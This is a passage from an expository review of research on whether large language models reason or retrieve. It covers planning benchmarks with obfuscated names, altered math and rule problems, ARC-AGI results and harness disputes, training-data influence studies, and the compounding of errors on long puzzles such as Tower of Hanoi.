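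The early reasoning models fit Kambhampati's argument less well. To rule out the possibility that Mystery Blocksworld was in o1-preview's training data, Valmeekam and colleagues generated a new version from random strings, and the model still solved 37.3% of the problems. In a second domain, which involves moving packages by truck and plane, it solved 94% of the plain problems and 52% of the obfuscated ones. The model therefore didn't depend entirely on names, but it did worse when they were obfuscated, so it didn't ignore them either.

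o1-preview was also expensive, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. On plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks, o1-preview's score fell to 23.6%.

### Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's 360 tasks

The most thorough retest so far, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026), comes from outside Kambhampati's group. It used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 newly generated tasks in each so that no model could have memorised the answers. These tasks were far harder than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than 1,000 steps.

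Each model received the rules and the task in the formal language that planners use, along with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL, a sound validation program, checked every action, and a task counted as solved only if the whole plan was valid. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task.

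Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best of the three classical planners, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234; it had won a 2023 competition track in which any valid plan counts. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings, which does not affect the planners' scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231.

| Domain, 45 tasks each | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | Did Gemini recognise it? |
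|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban: push boxes to targets | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers: collect samples and images | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
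| Spanner: collect tools and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks does not establish a firm ranking. It comes mostly from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same sequence of actions, and Gemini solved only about half as many Rovers tasks as the planner. Chance also plays a part, because there was only one attempt per task. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with the names removed than with the names included.

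In its written working, which Corrêa and colleagues could read, Gemini often identified a puzzle from its structure alone, for example Sokoban from a grid in which something pushes something else. In such cases, it may have retrieved methods it had met in training. Its score fell by seven tasks in the four domains it recognised, from 104 to 97, and by seven in the four it didn't, from 141 to 134. If recognition had saved its score, the score should have fallen much further in the domains it didn't recognise.

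The other models depended more on names than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 6% of its score. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 233 tasks to 203 (13%), GPT-5 from 205 to 152 (26%), and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93 (41%). GPT-4.1 fell from 20 to none, and GPT-3.5 solved none in either version. Stronger models did not always lose less. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer plain tasks than GPT-5 but fell only 12%, from 161 to 142. The gap that Kambhampati discovered still exists, but it is nearly closed in the strongest model.

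Corrêa and colleagues found valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt from there. Kambhampati could fairly say that the model remembered this textbook method. But carrying it out takes hundreds of actions, each of which has to be legal given all the earlier ones, and no training text contains the sequence for a newly generated task.

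Classical planners still need much less computing power, which is a strong argument for using them. They ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced considerably more intermediate reasoning when the names were missing, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Planners also never return an invalid plan, and they remain decisively better at finding the shortest one.

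### Kambhampati's position since 2023

Kambhampati has changed his view of reasoning models more than once. In 2023 he wrote that nothing he had read, verified or done gave him a compelling reason to believe that language models reason or plan. A week after o1-preview came out in September 2024, he and his co-authors called it an "approximate reasoner", fundamentally different from the approximate retrievers before it. They guessed that it might be running some kind of search that OpenAI had not disclosed.

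DeepSeek-R1 made that guess less plausible, since it did nearly as well on PlanBench by generating tokens in the ordinary way. In 2025 Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam were less certain about retrieval than before, writing that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models had moved beyond approximate retrieval. They recommended treating the models as better guessers and checking their answers with an external verifier.

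In 2026 Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that these models lie "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. When asked about the unit distance problem, an open problem in geometry that an OpenAI model solved that May, he called the times "wondrous". His working hypothesis is that intermediate tokens help a model whatever the words mean, much as mumbling helps a person jog a memory. His group supports this with experiments on swapped traces, described in a later section. He also said of models doing reasoning tasks that "most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm" behind the task.

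The phrase "most of the time" is a concession. In 2024 Kambhampati argued that language models could not plan by themselves, but a claim about what they usually learn allows for exceptions. He still demands an explanation of how models reach their answers. He objects to researchers who infer from a correct answer that a model must have reasoned its way there, and better scores do not resolve that objection.

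### What would refute approximate retrieval

In its 2024 form, the argument implied that removing the familiar names would eliminate most of a model's success. That prediction was wrong for Gemini 3.1 Pro on these eight domains.

The model may well now match problems by their structure instead of their names, as someone who still favours retrieval could argue. It then has to carry out the method correctly for 200 steps. A student solving an equation also matches a new problem to an abstract method and carries it out, so if this counts as retrieval, the term includes what most people call reasoning.

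Kambhampati's definition of retrieval as reconstructing a completion word by word makes the difficulty worse, because it describes how the output appears. Merrill and Sabharwal's hand-built transformers also produce output this way while running an exact algorithm. He also wrote that if further training on planning problems improved a model's guesses, this would only convert planning into memory-based retrieval and would not prove that the model can plan. Under that rule, no score could count as evidence against his claim. He has acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether a system, or a person, is remembering a solution or working it out.

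A testable version of the retrieval claim would state in advance what counts as similar. Researchers could take a model whose training data are public, measure how closely each test problem resembles its nearest training example, and compare problems that are equally hard for a classical planner. If accuracy fell steeply as the resemblance weakened, retrieval would be the better explanation. If accuracy hardly changed, even for problems much larger than any in the training data, the retrieval claim would be wrong in any useful sense. Outsiders cannot run this test on Gemini or GPT-5, whose training data are secret. The nearest substitute is to test a model on domains invented after its training ended, with rules unlike those of known puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues used new tasks from existing domains.

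Problems without a solution are another test, because a system that retrieves will usually find something that looks like a plan, whereas a complete search can establish that none exists. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, it identified 27 as impossible and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) described 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a formal model that the systems could not see. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it planned everything beforehand and 40% when it acted step by step. The systems recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of episodes. The four models included older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the result is weak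 evidence about the strongest models. Corrêa and colleagues scored only valid plans and didn't test whether models could recognise impossible tasks.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a more specific account of what may lie "in the middle". They gave 11 open models with up to 27 billion weights 1,040 questions about planning problems and analysed which questions each model got right. Two separate abilities explained the pattern well, while a single planning ability explained it poorly. The first, judging individual steps, such as whether an action is allowed and what it changes, improved with larger models and longer working. The second, judging the problem as a whole, such as whether a goal is reachable, barely improved with either.

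Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from the models' internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts, so the internal activity contained some information that the verdicts did not reflect. The same division may not exist in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is far larger than all 11 models. If it does, frontier models should follow a long plan accurately but still fail to detect that a goal is unreachable. That prediction is more precise than any that approximate retrieval has yielded so far.

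## Tests on altered and unfamiliar problems

A language model may answer a test question correctly because the question was in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Published test questions spread across the web, and developers train models on much of the web. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that many common tests overlap heavily with training data, and that even reworded copies, which simple filters miss, can affect a model's score.

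One way around it is to change the problems. The obfuscation tests that Kambhampati relies on change only the names. Other tests change more, and the meaning of a result depends on the change:

| Change | Example | If accuracy holds | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| New surface details | Other names or numbers in a school word problem | The model did not depend on remembering that exact question | It may have remembered the original, or the new numbers may be harder |
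| Added irrelevant facts | A remark about the size of some fruit | It can pick out what matters | It may have a habit of using every number it finds |
| Altered rules | Addition in base 9 | Its method works outside the usual conditions | Its method may be tied to the usual conditions |
| Wholly new tasks | A game without instructions | It can work out rules it was never given, unless it trained on close relatives | The cause could be perception, memory, planning or something else |

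### School problems with new numbers

The best-known test of new surface details is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned each of 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in every template 50 times, producing 50 versions of the same 100-question test, and ran 25 models on them.

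Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical rewritten version. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and accuracy fell further as the questions got longer. The drop from the original questions was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the original questions had leaked into the training data, and concluded that current models could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data.

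"GSM-Symbolic" also stressed how much the scores varied. Google's Gemma2-9B did over 12 percentage points better on its best version of the test than on its worst. But chance alone can produce a gap of that size. A solver with a fixed 85% chance of getting each question right would typically score about 16 points higher on its best test than on its worst across 50 tests of 100 questions each. The variation therefore shows that Gemma made mistakes, but it doesn't show why.

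*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the comparison on 20 open models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. With the original prompt format, performance changed significantly for only 8 of the 20. The rewritten questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges close, so some of the drop may come from harder arithmetic. The eight models also failed in different ways. Some were weak at arithmetic, while others lost track of which value belonged to which variable. These results weaken the sweeping conclusion drawn in 2024.

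Mirzadeh and colleagues' results with irrelevant facts are harder to explain away. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model tested lost accuracy on such questions, with the largest drop, more than 65%, in Phi-3-mini. The stronger models' accuracy did not recover when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant fact. A habit of using every number in the calculation would explain these errors, since school problems rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need. Schoolchildren may well have the same habit, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any.

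### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that models did well on and altered one assumption in each. For instance, they changed addition from base 10 to base 9, where the digits stop at 8. The procedure is the same one taught at school, except that it carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, a person adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so they write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63 instead of 62.

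These are GPT-4's results on four of the tasks when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predict a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% (guessing gives 50%) |
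| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues added an easier question to check whether GPT-4 had misunderstood the new rules. GPT-4 always identified where the knights and bishops stood, and it could usually give the next number in base 9. It understood the rules but often failed to apply them. It seems to have relied on memory, because it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses.

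However, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Sixteen examples cannot cover the thousands of possible sums, so the model must have had some adaptable method. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, which was a fair reading of GPT-4.

Models from 2025 and 2026 still lose accuracy on altered problems, though those trained to reason usually lose less. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". If a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Canberra, the new version offers that phrase instead of Canberra. A model that has learned the capital can still rule out the other three cities, but one that picks whichever option best fits the question will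 choose Sydney. Across 16 models, accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, and several large models did worse than chance. Accuracy fell much less for reasoning models, while a model's size was a poor predictor of its loss. The losses were also larger on a public test than on a private one, which suggests that some test questions were in the training data.

Models do worse with pictures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested whether five models could count the pieces on a chess board after one had been removed or swapped. They were right about 30% of the time. The three reasoning models all exceeded 26%, and the other two stayed below 10%. Some of these errors may come from misreading the image rather than from relying on memory of a standard board. In *GSM-Agent* (2025), which turns school word problems into tasks for agents with tools, the best model, o3, got 68%, and GPT-5 got 67%. The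 mathematics was no harder than in the original problems, so the difficulty came from the rest of the task. On *A2RBench* (2026), a set of abstract puzzles that also measures the effect of changing the symbols, GPT-5 solved only 38% of a 108-task subset.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys such failures and sorts them into three types. Robustness failures appear when a harmless change, such as reordering the options, alters the answer. Limitations affect a particular domain, such as working out what another person believes. Fundamental failures come from the models' architecture and training, and affect many tasks. The paper does not try to settle whether models reason as people do. Its list is useful, but "fundamental" is a risky label because the paper applies it to trouble with inferring rules from a few examples, and the leading models now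 score above 90% on the best-known test of that ability.

### ARC-AGI and its shortcuts

That test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which Chollet published in 2019 and which people now call ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and one more "before" grid. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the missing grid, with every cell correct. Models usually receive the grids as numbers, one for each colour. Here is an invented puzzle in the same format, based on one from ConceptARC, a simpler collection:

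| | Row of colours | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 5 8 | 5 |
| Example 2 | 2 4 9 | 4 |
| Test | 8 3 5 | ? |

Most people would answer 3, the colour in the middle. Chollet made every puzzle different so that remembered answers would be useless, and gave only a few examples so that a program could not learn the rule by training on many of them.

The first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles stayed hard for machines for five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. Then a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% at high effort. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5%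 on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, doubts that these scores reflect only reasoning on the spot. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the third version, describes how a developer could defeat the design by having a model write new puzzles and solve them, checking the solutions automatically, training the model on the working, and repeating this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a puzzle, called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, and the prompt had not mentioned them. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much it had been trained on such puzzles.

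Melanie Mitchell's group found another reason for doubt. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported a large gap between people and GPT-4 on ConceptARC. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap in accuracy was gone: with the puzzles in number form, o3 solved 77.1%, compared with 73% for people. But the researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it was the one the puzzle designers intended.

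On the real version of the middle-colour puzzle, Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happened to give the correct answer, but the numbers only stand for colours, so their order is irrelevant. In the invented puzzle above, the rule would also fit both examples but would give 5 for the test row instead of 3. When o3 could use programming tools, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

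The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw colours and the models saw numbers. People might take the same shortcuts if they saw numbers, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. Accuracy can also understate how well a model understands the puzzles. When o3 received them as images and could use tools, it stated the intended rule for 40% but solved only 29.2%, because it often understood the puzzle but failed to draw the answer. Beger and colleagues did not test any later models, so we can't assume the 27% applies to GPT-6.2.

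### A game without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts with a few keys or a pointer. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, and each level builds on the last. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblances to existing games, and they keep 110 of the games private.

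The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people needed on their first try:

1. For each level, h is the median number of actions among the people who finished it (the upper of the two middle values if there is a tie), and a is the AI's number.
2. The level score is min(1.15, h/a)². If people need 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.
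3. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 a weight of 5, and an unfinished level scores zero. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.
4. The final score is the average over all games.

An AI that takes twice as many actions as people on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth would therefore get 10/15 of 25%, or about 17%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, since only actions in the game count. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two out of ten testers finished each one. A typical person might not finish them all.

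No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and the models' reasoning. The models often saw what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and played them that way. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions with a false theory of what clicking did, kept the theory and got stuck on the second level. A sceptic would expect these mistakes from a system that matches new problems to remembered ones.

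It did not last. ARC Prize lists these scores for 2026:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

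Opus 5 was the first model to make substantial progress on the test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it finished five public games that no earlier model had finished. Less than six weeks later, GPT-6 had nearly solved the test.

### The dispute over harnesses

Part of that jump comes from the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize at first refused to report official scores with a special harness, because designers could build their own understanding of the games into it. It had seen this happen with a harness from Duke University, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize took the first result as proof that models could perceive the grids well enough, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the scores depend on perception, not planning.

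OpenAI objected to the official set-up, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only what it had written in its reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that in July OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its ordinary product, one that retains the reasoning and one that summarises old material when the text gets too long. The score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. Chollet replied that developers may not use harnesses made for the test, but may use general settings open to every customer if they report the settings and the cost.

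ARC Prize now publishes scores both with and without the model's reasoning retained. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with its reasoning retained. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the first set-up and 96.7% in the second.

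The higher score is the better comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The retained reasoning contains only what the model worked out while playing, with no outside hints about the game. The lower score also depends on whether the model writes down what it will need later, which is a useful but different skill. Both runs were expensive. The one that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

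### Answers and procedures in the training data

Ruis and colleagues searched the pretraining data of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, to find where models get their methods if they do not simply look up answers. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

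For every question, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's response. The exact way to find out would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare. That would be far too expensive, so they used influence functions, which approximate the effect from the model's gradients. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer:

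| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

The answers to many of the arithmetic steps were in the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them had little influence. For the slope questions, the influential documents often contained the formula, or computer code that applies it. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, which makes sense if it supplied a method. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models' approach to these problems was "unlike retrieval".

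The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the study could have missed a rare document containing the exact answer, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple sums. They also ignored later training and tested only problems that the models already solved reliably. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports the same idea with an experiment in which training a model on abstract procedures before ordinary text, code or mathematics improved what it learned afterwards. Reusing a stored method would still count as retrieval in Kambhampati's broad sense.

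### What passing proves

GPT-6 scored near 100% on private games it had never seen, which rules out the simplest form of memorisation, recalling solutions. Luck would explain little of the score, because the designers rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the easy first levels. Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The ARC Prize team had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and acknowledges that it was wrong.

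It is less clear how GPT-6 got so good. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes inside a game but not its earlier practice, which matters a great deal under Chollet's own definition of intelligence. The people tested have never trained for these games, whereas a developer could generate thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. The foundation warned about this in its paper. Outsiders don't know what GPT-6 trained on, so they cannot tell whether it learned the games quickly or had already practised on similar ones.

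Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, so success in one unfamiliar format can be a poor predictor of success in the next. The foundation argued in its paper that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a field and developers can check answers exactly, and that people are not limited in this way. GPT-6's result does not refute this argument, because a game that shows when a level is complete is easy to check and therefore easy to train on.

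ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. A more decisive test would use another new format, published only after the models had finished training. ARC-AGI-3's launch in March 2026 was not a clean test of this kind, because ARC Prize had released three sample games in July 2025. If GPT-6.2 did well on its first attempt at a successor to ARC-AGI-3, extra practice would no longer be a good explanation for its results.

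## Long problems and the compounding of errors

Even a solver who rarely slips on any one step will fail on a long enough problem. Some sceptics think language models fail on long problems for a deeper reason, that they never learned how the steps fit together. The claim goes back to *Faith and Fate* by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), who tested models on tasks such as multiplication, where going from three-digit to six-digit numbers raises the number of single-digit products from nine to 36. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) summarise the earlier paper as suggesting that language models lack the expressive power to compute functions composed of many simpler ones. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that intermediate tokens greatly extend what a transformer can compute, so this explanation is weak for models that write out their working.

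### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known version of the claim comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could control:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1, so 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8 |
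| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1, so 24 for n = 4 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 in a boat for two |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also ran some of the tests on OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and used a simulator to check every move.

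On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached larger puzzles before this happened. In Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

Claude's written working followed a similar pattern. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on to wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it produced wrong solutions first and the right one later. On the hardest puzzles, it produced no correct solution.

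The reasoning models also wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which accuracy collapsed, their working became shorter, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that extra working has a built-in limit.

### Output limits and programs

The simplest objection to the Tower of Hanoi result is that the models ran out of tokens. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) estimated that each move takes about ten tokens. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which is within the 64,000-token limit, but 13 disks need about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all sizes above 12 disks.

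The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that models cut their answers short, quoting one output that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first wrong move comes early, at around move 40 of 255. Cutting the answer short wouldn't explain that error, since it only leaves moves out.

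*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, which asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position reached so far. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so output length was not the main cause, at least for this model. Errors could still compound, because every move across all the prompts had to be right. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

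Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Their answers were very accurate and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one is little evidence of understanding. They compare it to a student who wants to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. A correct program shows that the model can state the general method, but not that it could have worked the method out.

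### River Crossing from three pairs

The models did worst on River Crossing, where Claude rarely got past the fourth move. But the original test included impossible cases. Lawsen noticed that a three-person boat cannot get six or more pairs across under these rules, so a model that correctly called one of these cases impossible would have scored zero on it.

Shojaee and colleagues now use only River Crossing cases with fewer than six pairs, and answer that most models already failed at three pairs, where 11 moves are enough. This is a good answer because small slips can't explain near-total failure over 11 moves. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete all 11 in about 90% of attempts. Claude could also complete the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has fewer worked examples of River Crossing, which would fit Kambhampati's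 retrieval account.

The Spanish replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, which tested only solvable cases, had more mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four, but a simple pattern solves that puzzle: two pairs cross and one pair comes back, repeated until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. These puzzles are much shorter, but few sequences of crossings solve them, and the solver has to find one.

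The three-pair result is therefore evidence of a real weakness in the models Apple tested, but not in reasoning models generally. Gemini's performance depended on how hard the solution was to find, and length mattered little.

### A supplied algorithm

Following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. Yet when Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. Goedecke argued in a blog post that this is unsurprising, because the algorithm appears often in training data and the models already know it. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they got the same result with Checker Jumping, whose algorithm is probably less familiar to the models.

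If Goedecke is right, the models failed to carry out a method they already had, and Raju and Netrapalli's experiment supports this. They gave ten disks random labels, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and supplied a rule for choosing which disk to move. The rule is to write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Its position from the right gives the disk's place in order of size, starting with the smallest. Move 6 is 110 in binary, so it moves the second-smallest disk. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 could get many moves right this way, but their accuracy still collapsed on long sequences. The rule leaves almost nothing to plan, so poor planning is unlikely to be the cause.

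### From step accuracy to length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out how long a solver lasts if it makes occasional slips. They assumed that the solver gets each step right with the same probability p, that errors are independent, and that it never corrects one. The derivation is short:

1. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting t steps right is pᵗ.
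2. To find the length H at which the chance of a flawless run has fallen to s, set pᴴ = s.
3. Taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s)/ln(p).

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is −0.693/−0.01005, or about 69 steps. Other values work in the same way:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

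Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the solver complete about ten times as many steps before it fails. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it could turn a system that fails after a page of calculation into one that completes ten pages. Sinha and colleagues point out that the length of real software tasks that models can complete could therefore keep growing exponentially even if gains on short tests are shrinking.

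The same arithmetic can support a pessimistic conclusion. Lawsen attributes to "Faith and Fate" the argument that long outputs will inevitably contain errors. In Lawsen's example, a model that is 99.99% accurate per token produces 10,000 tokens without an error only about 37% of the time. Whether the formula supports optimism or pessimism depends on how quickly per-step accuracy rises and whether models catch their errors.

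### Where the assumptions fail

Sinha and colleagues tested execution on its own with a very simple task, for which the prompt supplied the plan and all the knowledge needed. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written working, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small open models, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so p was not constant.

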